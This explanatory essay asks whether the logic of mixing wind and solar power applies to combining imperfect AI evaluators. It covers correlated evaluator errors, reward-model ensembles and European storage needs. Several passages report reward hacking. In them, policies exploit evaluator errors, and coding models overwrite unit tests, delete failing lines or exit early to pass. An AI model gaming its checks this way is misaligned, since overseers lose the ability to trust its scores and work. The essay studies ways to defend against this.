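# Combining imperfect AI evaluators: does the logic of mixing wind and solar power carry over?

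## Reward signals, evaluators and correlated errors

AI developers shape the behaviour of their models largely through scores. A model produces an answer, an evaluator rates it, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. The evaluator can be a person, another AI model, or a mechanical check such as a test that a computer program must pass. For most of the work that people want from these models, every evaluator makes some mistakes, and a model can learn those mistakes during training. The practical question is whether developers can combine several unreliable evaluators so that no single weakness determines what a model learns.

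Wind and sunshine are both unreliable, but in Europe they tend to be weak at different times, so a mix of wind and solar power needs less storage than either would alone. Whether the same reasoning applies to AI evaluators depends on how their errors are correlated.

### How a score becomes a training signal

The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model in training, called the policy, writes a response to a prompt. An evaluator gives the response a score, called the reward signal, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, in which the algorithm maximises the expected score while a penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from its starting point. A simpler method, best-of-K selection,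 leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates K responses to the same prompt, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one.

People are the most trusted evaluators, but they are slow and expensive, so developers rely heavily on automatic ones. A reward model learns from human comparisons to predict which outputs people prefer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets out the usual assumption that the probability of a person choosing one response over another depends only on the difference d between their rewards, through the formula 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Equal rewards give even odds, and a one-point gap gives the higher-reward response about a 73% chance of being chosen. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score or compare outputs. The prompt contains the scoring criteria, the question and, if there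 is one, the correct answer. A verifier is a mechanical check of correctness, such as an answer key, a unit test or a proof checker. It is very hard to get an invalid proof past a good proof checker, but few tasks come with one.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its score by exploiting an evaluator's errors instead of doing the task better. Policies can exploit mechanical checks too. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists cases in which coding models passed without a correct solution by overwriting the unit tests, deleting the lines that would have flagged a fault, or ending the program early.

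A preference for long answers is a common example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes how reward models learn to treat length as a sign of quality, because longer responses win disproportionately often in human comparison data, and how policies trained against those models then write longer answers. The bias is also hard to fix. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer of about 170 words and a padded correct answer of about 480. An older reward model picked the correct answer over the wrong one much more often when the correct one was padded. Several newer models, whose makers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, made the opposite mistake and marked correct answers down for being long.

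Reward hacking is difficult to observe in practice because nobody knows the true quality of each response to compare with the score. Wang and colleagues therefore deliberately added a flaw to the reward. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on an LLM judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the response contained self-praise. On an instruction-following dataset, the hacking began at around step 478, after which the total score kept climbing while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. The resulting model scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 for a model they trained without the bonus.

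### Shared and individual error

Suppose a developer scores each response with a panel, a set of evaluators whose scores combine into one. The aggregation rule, the way of combining them, could be a majority vote, the minimum or a weighted mean. The plain mean is the easiest to analyse. For each member of the panel,

score = true quality + error.

An evaluator's error is the difference between its score and the quality the developer cares about. Variance, written σ², is the average squared distance of an evaluator's errors from their mean, and it measures how noisy the evaluator is. Correlation, written ρ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how two evaluators' errors move together. At 1 the errors rise and fall in step, at 0 they have no tendency to move together or apart, and at −1 one rises whenever the other falls.

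Some evaluator errors don't affect training. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate out the constant offset that an evaluator may add to every response to a given prompt. If a judge gives every answer one point too many, the extra point cancels out in any comparison, and the same answer wins. Errors that depend on the response, such as an extra point for every additional paragraph, are harmful because they can change which answer wins.

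Errors of this harmful kind split further:

error = shared error + individual error.

Each evaluator's error is the sum of a shared error, which is the same for all members of the panel, and an individual error. If the individual errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the shared error, the mean of J evaluators has an error variance equal to the variance of the shared error plus the variance of the individual error divided by J. Adding members therefore shrinks only the individual part. In this model, ρ is the fraction of each evaluator's error variance that is shared.

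*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) illustrates the distinction. Soumik showed five LLM judges pairs of answers that deserved a tie, and measured bias as how often each judge chose one type of answer minus how often it chose the other, so zero means no bias. When one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long, the judges' biases differed in direction: +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. The average is about +0.18, well under half the largest figure. When the answers differed only in formatting, all five judges favoured headings and bullet points (markdown) over plain prose, with biases ranging from +0.10 to +0.76 and averaging +0.53.

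Combining the judges therefore cancels part of the preference for length, which varies between them, but leaves most of the preference for markdown, which they largely share. Readability doesn't seem to fully explain the markdown preference, since two human annotators who looked at 30 of the pairs chose the markdown version only 57% of the time, whereas four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. All five models date from 2024 and 2025, so the numbers have probably changed since.

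Splitting error into shared and individual parts describes only panels whose errors have zero or positive correlation, because a common component makes errors move together. The length figures hint that errors can also be negatively correlated, as when one evaluator overrates long answers and another underrates them. Negative correlation reduces a panel's combined error more than independence does.

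### How much averaging removes

The general formula covers both cases. Take J evaluators, each with error variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation over all pairs. The mean error is the sum of the J errors divided by J. Its variance therefore contains J terms of size σ², one for each evaluator, and J(J−1) terms that average ρσ², one for each ordered pair, all divided by J². This simplifies to

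variance of the mean = σ²(1/J + ((J−1)/J)ρ).

With independent errors the variance would just be σ²/J. Asking how many independent evaluators would give the same variance as the actual panel leads to the effective number of evaluators:

effective number = J/(1 + (J−1)ρ).

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, derive the same expression for panels of LLM judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to a real panel and found that nine judges amounted to two effective votes. The formulas give the following results for panels of two and of ten.

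| Average correlation ρ | Variance, two evaluators | Effective number, two evaluators | Variance, ten evaluators | Effective number, ten evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25σ² | 4 | impossible | impossible |
| 0 | 0.5σ² | 2 | 0.1σ² | 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.7σ² | 1.4 | 0.46σ² | 2.2 |

Two evaluators whose errors have a correlation of −0.5 are equivalent to four independent ones. At a correlation of 0.4, two are equivalent to less than one and a half independent evaluators, and ten are equivalent to only slightly more than two.

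The "impossible" entries would give the mean a negative variance, which is ruled out because the average correlation among J evaluators must be at least −1/(J−1). That limit is −1 for two evaluators, −0.5 for three, about −0.11 for ten and about −0.01 for a hundred, so only very small panels can have strong negative correlation throughout. If A errs in the opposite direction from B, and B in the opposite direction from C, then A and C tend to err in the same direction. A large panel can still contain two groups whose errors offset each other, but evaluators within each group err in the same direction.

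When ρ is positive, the variance of the mean approaches ρσ² as J grows but never falls below it, and the effective number of evaluators approaches 1/ρ, which is 2.5 at a correlation of 0.4. Evaluators beyond about 1/ρ still add something, though not much for the money. At ρ = 0.4, three evaluators are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and ten are worth about 2.2. Acharya and colleagues' conclusion that the additional members add essentially nothing is therefore somewhat too strong. The variance also has a floor when evaluators are not equally noisy. Li, Yu and Li (2026) give the version for unequal judges in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, using covariance, which is the correlation of two errors multiplied by both their standard deviations (the square roots of their variances). For panels of m judges drawn at random from a fixed pool, the average variance of the mean equals the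 average covariance between judges plus a remainder that shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

All of this concerns error that fluctuates around zero. Averaging does not reduce a consistent bias in the same way, because the bias of the mean is the mean of the judges' biases. Acharya and colleagues consider failures such as a judge whose garbled output the software records as a score of zero, or a judge that rates everything near the maximum. They prove that if a failing judge's error is unbounded, the bias of the mean is unbounded too, whatever the panel size. On a scale from 0 to 10, a single broken judge can shift the mean only by a limited amount, which shrinks as the panel grows. But if every judge fails in the same way on a tenth of the responses, the expected bias is the same for a panel of three as for a panel of three hundred.

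### From portfolios to panels

The rule for the variance of a sum was already in statistics textbooks when Markowitz (1952) used it in *Portfolio Selection* to explain why investors spread their money, and he referred readers to one of those textbooks for the proof. An investor who cared only about expected return would put everything into the security with the highest expected return, but one who also dislikes variance will usually hold a mixture. The choice of mixture depends on how the returns on the holdings move together.

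Markowitz rejected the argument that with enough securities the ups and downs would average out almost completely: "The returns from securities are too intercorrelated." He gave the example of a portfolio of sixty railway securities, which is less well diversified than one of the same size spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. In *Markowitz Revisited* (1976) he called the resulting limit the "law of the average covariance". This limit is the same as the floor in the previous calculation, with returns in place of errors.

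*Diversification Across Predictors* (2026) points out that the variance of a portfolio of securities and the error of an averaged prediction have the same mathematical structure, and credits the statistician Leo Breiman with showing that the gain from combining predictors depends on their average correlation. Kohli applied the portfolio method to LLM judges by testing what he called Markowitz-optimal weights, which use the measured correlations between judges' errors to reduce the correlated error in the vote. The results were inconsistent across the four datasets. On one, the weights closed about a fifth of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy that independent judges would have reached, but on another they did worse than a simple majority vote.

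Markowitz said that using his method requires reasonable estimates of returns and covariances. Investors can at least start from past returns, but no one can record an evaluator's errors without knowing the true quality of what it scored.

Energy economists have used the same portfolio arithmetic to decide where to put wind and solar plants. Nobody seems to have published a comparison between mixing power sources and mixing evaluators, so the analogy still needs to be tested. The benefit of combining sources depends heavily on the sign of the correlation between them. Power sources that tend to be weak at different times correspond to the top row of the table, where two sources are worth four independent ones, while the LLM judges in Kohli's panel are close to the bottom row.

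## How mixing wind and solar reduces the need for storage and backup

Winds over Europe are strongest in winter, and sunshine is strongest in summer. Energy researchers call this complementarity, meaning that one source tends to be strong when another is weak. It is valuable because electricity supply has to match demand at every moment. A continent powered by wind and sun needs storage to carry surplus energy into times of shortage, or backup power stations that operators can switch on when wind and sun fall short.

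### The seasonal calculation for Europe

In *Seasonal optimal mix of wind and solar power*, Heide, von Bremen and colleagues (2010) asked how much wind and solar power Europe should build if it used no other sources of electricity. They used weather data from 2000 to 2007 to calculate what wind turbines and solar panels would have produced in each cell of a grid, with cells roughly 47 by 48 kilometres. They then added up the results, assuming that power lines could carry any amount of electricity anywhere on the continent. Wind output was about twice as high at its winter peak as at its summer low, while solar output varied about as much but peaked in summer. Electricity demand (load) peaks in winter, as wind does, but varies much less than either source.

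For each of the 96 months, Heide and colleagues calculated the mismatch between supply and load:

Δ(t) = a·W(t)/⟨W⟩ + b·S(t)/⟨S⟩ − L(t)/⟨L⟩

W(t), S(t) and L(t) are the wind output, solar output and load in month t, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all 96 months. Dividing each quantity by its average puts all three on the same scale, where 1 is an average month. The coefficients a and b are the shares of the load that wind and solar cover on average, and add up to 1 if there are no other sources. A positive mismatch is a surplus and a negative mismatch is a shortage.

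Surpluses go into storage and shortages come out of it, so the storage level H changes from month to month as follows:

H(t) = H(t−1) + η_in·Δ(t) in a month of surplus

H(t) = H(t−1) + Δ(t)/η_out in a month of shortage

The two η terms are the charging and discharging efficiencies, which both equal 1 for a perfect store. The required store size is the difference between the highest and lowest levels of H over the eight years.

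Heide and colleagues then varied the wind share and found that the best share depended on the measure. The standard deviation of the mismatch was lowest at 62% wind. The required storage was smallest at 47% wind, although the curve is rather flat there. When they left out the highest and lowest 5% of storage levels, the minimum was more pronounced and moved to 57%. These shares differ partly because the standard deviation ignores the order of the months, whereas storage depends on it. Three months of shortage in a row drain a store three times as far as three similar months with surpluses in between.

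The best mix was 55% wind and 45% solar. With storage that lost no energy, Europe would need to store about one and a half months of average load, or 400 terawatt-hours (TWh, each a billion kilowatt-hours). Wind alone or solar alone would need about twice as much. Energy losses increase the storage needed but don't change the best mix. Hydrogen storage, which in the model loses 40% of the energy on the way in and 40% on the way out, needs about 480 TWh. With equal shares of wind and solar, it also needs 28% more generation to make up for the losses.

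Even when halved, the storage requirement is still large. Heide and colleagues pointed out that even ten times Germany's capacity for pumped hydro, the main form of large-scale storage at the time, would be too small by a factor of more than a hundred.

### A two-season example

A simplified year with two seasons shows where the saving comes from. Suppose that, relative to a seasonal average of 1, wind produces 1.4 in winter and 0.6 in summer, solar produces 0.5 and 1.5, and the load is 1.1 and 0.9. Wind alone then leaves a surplus of 0.3 every winter and an equal shortage every summer, while solar alone leaves a shortage of 0.6 every winter and an equal surplus every summer.

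These mismatches always have opposite signs, and solar's is twice as large as wind's, so they cancel if wind gets twice the weight. With a two-thirds share of wind, the supply is:

winter: (2/3 × 1.4) + (1/3 × 0.5) = 1.1

summer: (2/3 × 0.6) + (1/3 × 1.5) = 0.9

Supply equals load in both seasons, and the system needs no storage at all.

If one winter is weak for both sources, with wind at 1.0 and solar at 0.4, the mix supplies 0.8 against a load of 1.1, so the store has to provide 0.3. A single-source system needs storage for the bad winter on top of its ordinary seasonal swing. With wind alone, the store is already at its usual low point when the winter begins. It loses 0.1 over the winter, when it would normally gain 0.3, and another 0.3 the following summer. It ends up 0.4 below its usual low point and 0.7 below its usual high point.

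| System | Storage needed in ordinary years | Storage needed with one bad winter |
|---|---|---|
| Wind only | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Solar only | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Two-thirds wind, one-third solar | 0 | 0.3 |

The unit is the load of an average season. The best share of wind is still two-thirds, and this mix needs less than half the storage that either source would need alone. But all of that storage is there to cover one season, and the mix needs a little extra generation to refill it afterwards because ordinary years leave no surplus.

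Suppose the bad winter comes once in forty years. Over those eighty seasons, the correlation between wind and solar output is still −0.99, and the average shortage is less than 0.4% of a season's load. A planner who saw only those two figures would probably conclude that the system needs hardly any storage.

### Different aims favour different mixes

The load affects the best mix as much as the weather does. If the load in the example peaked in summer instead, at 0.9 in winter and 1.1 in summer, the wind share that met it exactly would fall from 67% to 44%. If solar output also varied less over the year, as it does closer to the equator, with 0.8 in winter and 1.2 in summer, the wind share would fall further, to 17%.

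*Features of a fully renewable US electricity system* (Becker, Frew and colleagues, 2014) applied essentially the same mismatch and storage equations to ten regions of the United States, using 32 years of weather data. It found that a mix with about 80% solar minimises storage, because air conditioning raises the load in summer and sunshine is less seasonal than in Europe. That mix needed less than half the storage of wind alone.

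Using the same data with a different aim, they got nearly the opposite result. They assumed no storage, so surplus energy is wasted and backup power stations cover every hour of shortage. A mix of about 80% wind minimised the energy that the backup had to supply, and the best share of wind rose to 90% when they pooled the whole country. The results differ because nights matter little when storage can carry energy from one season to the next, but without storage a system that relies on solar needs backup after every sunset. In a simple example, wind supplies a steady 1, solar supplies 2 by day and 0 by night, and the load is 1.1 by day and 0.9 by night. A mix of 90% wind then meets the load exactly.

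In Europe, too, the mix that minimises backup energy contains more wind than the mix that minimises storage. Rodriguez, Becker and colleagues (2013), in *Transmission needs across a fully renewable European power system*, calculated that about 71% wind minimises backup energy, compared with roughly half for storage. Even with the best mix for each country, 24% of the electricity came at the wrong time if countries did not trade, and 15% if they could trade without limit. Jerez, Espinosa and colleagues (2026), in *The champion 50–50 strategy against renewable energy droughts in Europe*, considered a third aim, protection against long periods of low output. Using data for 1950 to 2025, they found that mixes of about half wind and half solar came close to the best result across countries, whatever the length and severity of the shortage.

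In the American regions, the wind share could vary across a range of 10 to 25 percentage points without raising storage needs more than one percent of the load above the minimum. A planner who slightly misjudges the best mix therefore needs little extra storage, but one who optimises for the wrong aim could build mostly solar where mostly wind was needed.

The best mix also depends on what else is on the grid. Heide and colleagues also modelled a Europe in which fossil and nuclear plants with constant output cover part of the load. When those plants cover 73% or more, the best supplement is wind alone. European solar output is high in the seasons when load is low, so by itself it worsens the seasonal mismatch. Solar becomes useful only once there is enough wind power that its winter surplus needs offsetting. The equivalent in a panel would be an evaluator that does badly by itself and is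 worth including only because its errors offset another member's.

### How researchers measure complementarity

*A review on the complementarity of renewable energy sources* (Jurasz, Canales and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes complementarity in time, such as winter wind and summer sun in one region, from complementarity in space, such as wind blowing in one region while another is calm. The studies it reviews most often measure complementarity with the Pearson correlation coefficient, for which −1 is the best possible value.

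A common alternative, Kendall's coefficient, uses only the direction of change. It compares every pair of moments and counts the pairs in which both sources moved in the same direction (C) and the pairs in which they moved in opposite directions (D). For n moments, the coefficient is (C − D)/(n(n−1)/2), which also runs from −1 to 1. A few very large values affect it less than they affect the Pearson coefficient.

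Either measure can give different results on different time scales. Jurasz and colleagues cite a 1979 study of Iowa in which wind and sunshine complemented each other strongly over the year but only slightly from day to day.

The seasonal pattern is strong in Europe. Hu, Koning and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of a Paris-proof scenario for future supply*, found seasonal correlations between −0.6 and −0.9 for wind and solar output across regions. They also warned that a correlation describes the whole range of outcomes and is a poor guide to how often the extremes coincide (tail dependence). The bad winter in the two-season example is an artificial case of this problem. Hu and colleagues therefore estimated the probability of low output in one country when output is also low in the rest of Europe. The risk remained significant even if power could flow freely across the continent, and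 it was highest for Poland and the countries of central western Europe.

### Renewable droughts and the storage they require

A renewable drought is a long period in which wind and solar output are both well below average. The German word for it, *Dunkelflaute*, means roughly "dark lull". In *Multi-threshold time series analysis enables characterization of variable renewable energy droughts*, Kittel and Schill (2024) searched for such periods in 38 years of weather data covering 33 European countries. They counted a period as a drought if its average output was below a chosen fraction of the long-run mean. Because the results depend heavily on that fraction, they repeated the search for values from 10% to 100%.

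Mixing solar, onshore wind and offshore wind shortened the longest droughts. Averaged over thresholds and countries, the longest drought for the mix was 64% shorter than for solar alone, 52% shorter than for onshore wind and 47% shorter than for offshore wind. With the threshold at 75% of normal output, Germany's longest drought lasted 291 days for solar, 303 for onshore wind and 209 for offshore wind, but 106 for the mix.

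Perfect power links with the rest of Europe cut the 106 days to 55. The 55-day drought came in the winter of 1996/97. Kittel and Schill's model already mixed the sources and had unlimited links, so nothing in it could remove this drought. Output during the drought averaged 47% of its long-run mean, and some wind or sun was always available somewhere in Europe.

Linking countries shortened the longest onshore wind drought by 46% on average but the longest solar drought by only 1%, because winter reaches every country at the same time. Within that solar average, northern countries gained from the links, while some sunny southern ones did worse than on their own. Solar panels in 33 countries are a little like Markowitz's sixty railway securities, because they have bad periods together. Adding a different kind of source helped much more than adding solar in more countries.

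Large-scale weather patterns can explain many of the shared bad periods. In *Meteorological drivers of co-occurring renewable energy droughts in Europe*, van Duinen, van der Most and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,600 years of weather to collect enough extreme cases, counting a week of low output and high demand as a drought. Simultaneous droughts in several countries were most likely under two patterns. One is blocking, in which a stationary area of high pressure diverts the usual westerly winds. The other is the negative phase of the North Atlantic Oscillation, when the pressure difference that drives those winds is weak. The negative phase doubles the risk of drought in northern Europe and lowers it in Spain and Portugal, while blocking has the opposite effect in those regions. Even so, the droughts often covered areas too large for countries to rely on imports, and van Duinen and colleagues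 concluded that Europe needs robust backup.

The worst drought largely determines how much storage a system needs. Roth and Schill (2023), in *Geographical balancing of wind power decreases storage needs*, explain this in terms of runs of shortage. A run begins when load exceeds wind and solar output, and ends only when surpluses have made up for the accumulated shortage. Storage has to be large enough to cover the largest run. In their model of twelve central European countries, power links between countries reduced the storage needed by about 30%, because the countries' largest runs did not fully coincide. Differences in wind patterns accounted for around four-fifths of that reduction.

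Kittel, Roth and Schill (2024), in *Long-duration electricity storage needs for coping with Dunkelflaute events in Europe*, calculated the cheapest fully renewable system for each of 35 weather years. With the electricity and hydrogen links that European grid operators plan, the median year called for 170 TWh of long-duration storage. The worst year, 1996/97 again, called for 351 TWh, about 7% of Europe's annual electricity demand and 42% more than the next-worst year. With perfect links, the median was 91 TWh and the maximum 159 TWh. (Heide and colleagues' 400 TWh is not directly comparable, since their system had no other sources and no spare generation to reduce the need for storage.)

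The choice of years can therefore hide the problem. Kittel and colleagues note that the European grid operators' 2022 development plan used only the weather years 1995, 2008 and 2009 for its long-term scenarios. In their own model, the corresponding years needed between 103 and 239 TWh of storage, so a planner who built enough for the worst of them would still be far short in a winter like 1996/97. Heide and colleagues' weather data also left out that winter, because it began in 2000.

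### What corresponds to what in a panel of evaluators

The mathematics carries over directly. Write w, s and l for wind output, solar output and load, each divided by its average. Because the shares a and b add up to 1,

aw + bs − l = a(w − l) + b(s − l).

The mismatch of a mix is thus the weighted mean of the mismatches each source would have alone. Likewise, the error of a panel that uses a weighted mean is the weighted mean of its members' errors, so the variance formula for a panel also applies to a mix of sources.

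| Power system | Panel of evaluators | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Load | True quality | Grid operators measure load, but developers rarely know true quality |
| Wind and solar output | The evaluators' scores | Outputs add up to a supply, but scores are estimates of one quantity |
| Shares of wind and solar | Weights in the aggregation rule | Planners can calculate good shares from weather records, but good weights depend on errors that are hard to observe |
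| Mismatch | Panel error | A mismatch is visible at once, but a panel error may never come to light |
| Renewable drought | Simultaneous failure | A drought shows up as low output, but a simultaneous failure can look like agreement |
| Storage and backup | Human checking | Stored energy is as good as any other, but human checkers make mistakes too |

A country that doubles its wind turbines gets roughly twice the wind power, so planners can reduce shortages by building more capacity than the average load requires. In Kittel and colleagues' model, this happens when storage is expensive. Counting the same judge's score twice adds no information, because a score is an estimate rather than a supply. Energy can also be stored, so an autumn surplus can cover a shortage in January, but a judge's overrating of one answer doesn't correct its underrating of another. Human checking is therefore closer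 to backup than to storage. Evaluators do have one advantage in that a single accurate one would make the rest of the panel unnecessary, whereas a perfectly timed wind farm would still supply only its own share of the electricity.

The energy result also depends on five conditions, which evaluators may not meet.

1. The weather does not react to the grid. Heide and colleagues could scale up Europe's wind capacity about fivefold in their model and keep the same seasonal pattern, because winds do not die down wherever people come to rely on them. Even climate change should have little effect by mid-century if the world meets the Paris targets. Hu and colleagues project that average output in each country would change by at most 3% for wind and 2% for solar. A policy in training, on the other hand, changes its behaviour in response to the scores it receives.

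2. The opposite patterns have physical causes. The tilt of the Earth's axis gives Europe more sunshine in summer, and the larger temperature contrast between the tropics and the Arctic gives it stronger winds in winter, so planners can expect both patterns to continue. When Soumik found that some LLM judges favoured padded answers and others slightly disfavoured them, no comparable cause guaranteed that the next versions of those models would differ in the same way.

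3. Decades of records exist. AlphaGalileo's *Expensive buffers could keep Europe's renewable power affordable* (2026), a press release on a study by Grochowicz, Bloomfield and Victoria, describes a test of a future European power system against 80 years of weather data. Records of that length are still short for rare events, given that a single winter set the maximum in Kittel and colleagues' results. Developers replace LLM judges far too often to build up anything similar.

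4. Researchers can measure load independently of wind and solar output. Heide and colleagues took it from the grid operators' figures, so finding the mismatch was a matter of subtraction. For a panel, the same subtraction requires a measure of quality that does not come from the evaluators under test.

5. A reserve covers what remains. The power system that Grochowicz and colleagues modelled needs backup for cold, still periods in winter, and the backup stands idle for most of the rest of the time. That makes it hard to finance, even though the system can't do without it. Human checkers kept for the cases that a panel gets wrong would probably be hard to fund for the same reason. They would also need some way of finding those cases, whereas a grid operator can see a shortage as it happens.

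## The case for combining evaluators

Wind and solar output are negatively correlated, but averaging evaluators' judgments helps even when their errors are only partly independent. Supporters of combining evaluators therefore hope that a few mediocre ones, which developers can already use cheaply, can together judge as well as an excellent one that nobody has.

### Majority votes

The oldest argument for combining evaluators is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. In the theorem, an odd number of people vote on two options, one of which is correct. Each person independently picks the correct option with probability p. If p is above one half, the majority is right more often than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

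Suppose three judges compare two answers, and each independently identifies the better one 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five judges the figure is 83.7%, and with nine it is 90.1%.

When each judge is right more than half the time, larger panels do better because two added judges are more likely to correct a wrong verdict than to overturn a right one. They can change the verdict only if it was decided by one vote and they both vote against it. In that case, the other votes cancel, leaving one deciding vote that is right with probability p. The new judges then correct a wrong verdict with probability (1 − p)p² and overturn a right one with probability p(1 − p)², which are 0.147 and 0.063 for p = 0.7. If p is below one half, adding judges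 does more harm than good. For example, three judges who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time.

The theorem also assumes that votes are independent, which isn't true of real judges like those in Kohli's panel. *Jury theorems*, an overview of such results, distinguishes the claim that larger groups do better than smaller ones from the claim that huge groups are infallible. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) argue that the second claim rests on an independence assumption that voters notoriously violate. They prove instead, from premises they consider defensible, that larger groups do better than smaller ones but remain fallible. This weaker conclusion is enough for supporters of panels, who only want a better evaluator.

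### Squared error and disagreement

Most evaluators used in training give scores instead of votes. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact formula for this case. Let f be the true quality of a response, V_a the score from evaluator a, and V the weighted mean of the scores, with weights w_a that add up to 1. Then

(V − f)² = Σ w_a(V_a − f)² − Σ w_a(V_a − V)²

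The panel's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus their disagreement. To prove this, we write V_a − f as (V_a − V) + (V − f), square it and take the weighted average. The cross term disappears because the differences V_a − V average to zero.

For example, suppose a response deserves a 6 and two judges give it 8 and 5. Their squared errors are 4 and 1, which average 2.5. The mean score is 6.5, so the panel's squared error is only 0.25, and the disagreement of 2.25 accounts for the difference. If the judges had given 8 and 7 instead, their squared errors would still be 4 and 1, but the mean would be 7.5 and the panel's squared error would be 2.25. The judges are equally accurate in both cases, but the panel is more accurate in the first because they err in opposite directions.

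The formula holds for every response, whether or not the evaluators are independent or unbiased. Since disagreement is never negative, the mean's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error. But the mean can easily do worse than the best member, as in the second case, where the better judge has a squared error of 1.

Disagreement is also useful because a developer can calculate it without knowing the true quality. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that the members' average error on a response must be large when they disagree widely, but it may also be large when they agree, because they could all be making the same mistake. They tested using disagreement to choose training examples for five small neural networks that were learning a simple function. The networks learned it better when each new example was the one they disagreed about most, out of 800 random candidates,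 than when it was chosen at random. A developer could use the same method to decide which responses people should check.

### A guarantee for training on the mean

Both of these results assume that the responses are fixed, but in training the policy moves towards whatever the panel scores highly. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to this setting. It uses the standard training objective, in which a penalty of strength λ keeps the policy near its starting point. The best policy for this objective multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(r/λ), where r is the reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

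If a reward model overrates a response by N, it therefore multiplies that response's weight by e^(N/λ). An error of one point multiplies the weight by about 7 at λ = 0.5 and by about 55 at λ = 0.25. When the penalty is weak, a modest error can have a large effect on what the policy writes.

Suppose a developer draws n reward models independently from one distribution, for example by repeating the same training run with different random seeds, and trains a policy on their mean. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the models are unbiased, then as n grows, the policy's expected true reward approaches the level a perfect reward model would produce with the same λ. Their bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the bound takes four times as many models.

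"Unbiased" is a strong assumption. It means that for every prompt and every response, the average score over all the reward models the process could have produced equals the true quality. Overrating some responses can't be offset by underrating others. If the training data make a typical reward model score long answers too highly, the theorem still applies, but the policy approaches the one that the biased average would produce. Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the "herding" towards shared mistakes that Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) observed in experiments.

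The theorem also doesn't help much in choosing the size of a panel. Its bound contains a constant that depends on λ, and for rewards between −1 and 1 and λ = 0.1, the paper gives a worst-case value of nearly 5 billion for that constant. The paper includes no experiments with panels of reward models, so evidence on small panels has to come from other work.

### Early experiments with reward models

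In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested panels in a setting where they could calculate the true reward. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as a stand-in for human preferences to label pairs of responses. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels because human annotators disagree about that often. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed.

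The study compared three rules for combining the five scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The third rule penalises responses that the models disagree about.

In best-of-K selection, with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the panels raised the final true reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average result for a single reward model. With noisy labels, however, the mean did not prevent reward hacking, and the true reward fell as K increased beyond a certain point. Neither the minimum nor the variance penalty had this problem.

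In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced reward hacking but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered performance. Disagreement within the panel helps explain the difference. When the policy trained on the mean of reward models trained on noisy labels, the variance among their scores grew about 2.5-fold, compared with only about 20% under the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had probably found responses that one or two of the models overrated.

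The benefit levelled off quickly, with little difference between four models and five. The floor in the variance formula would predict this for models with the same data, architecture and pretraining. Perhaps more surprisingly, changing only the random seed produced large gains.

Running five reward models takes five times as much compute as running one. To avoid this, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, averaged the parameters (weights) of several reward models to get a single one. This works only if all the models start from the same pretrained model, because the parameters of unrelated models don't correspond to each other. Within that limit, Ramé and colleagues varied the models by changing the order of the training data, the training settings and the exact starting checkpoint.

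In a test on summaries of online posts, a policy trained with an average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with the best single reward model. The large language model that judged these comparisons had also labelled the reward models' training data, so the figure reflects that model's judgments, and people might have chosen differently. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed reward hacking but did not improve the best result.

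Averaging parameters also treats errors differently from averaging scores. In a simplified model, Ramé and colleagues show that a feature that a training run learns with probability p receives a weight of p when developers average the scores, but p² when they average the parameters. A quirk that appears in one run out of five therefore keeps 20% of its influence under score averaging and 4% under parameter averaging, while a feature that every run learns keeps its full influence under either method. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every reward model relied on summary length, the averaged model would probably do so too.

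### Panels of small LLM judges

LLM judges from different companies have less in common than reward models that differ only in their random seed. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) tested, in place of GPT-4, then the usual judge, a panel of three smaller models: Command R from Cohere, Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. Each judge decided whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer, and the majority vote was the panel's verdict. The table gives each judge's agreement with human annotators as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

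| Question set | GPT-4 | Best small judge | Panel of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 (Haiku) | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 (Command R) | 0.906 |
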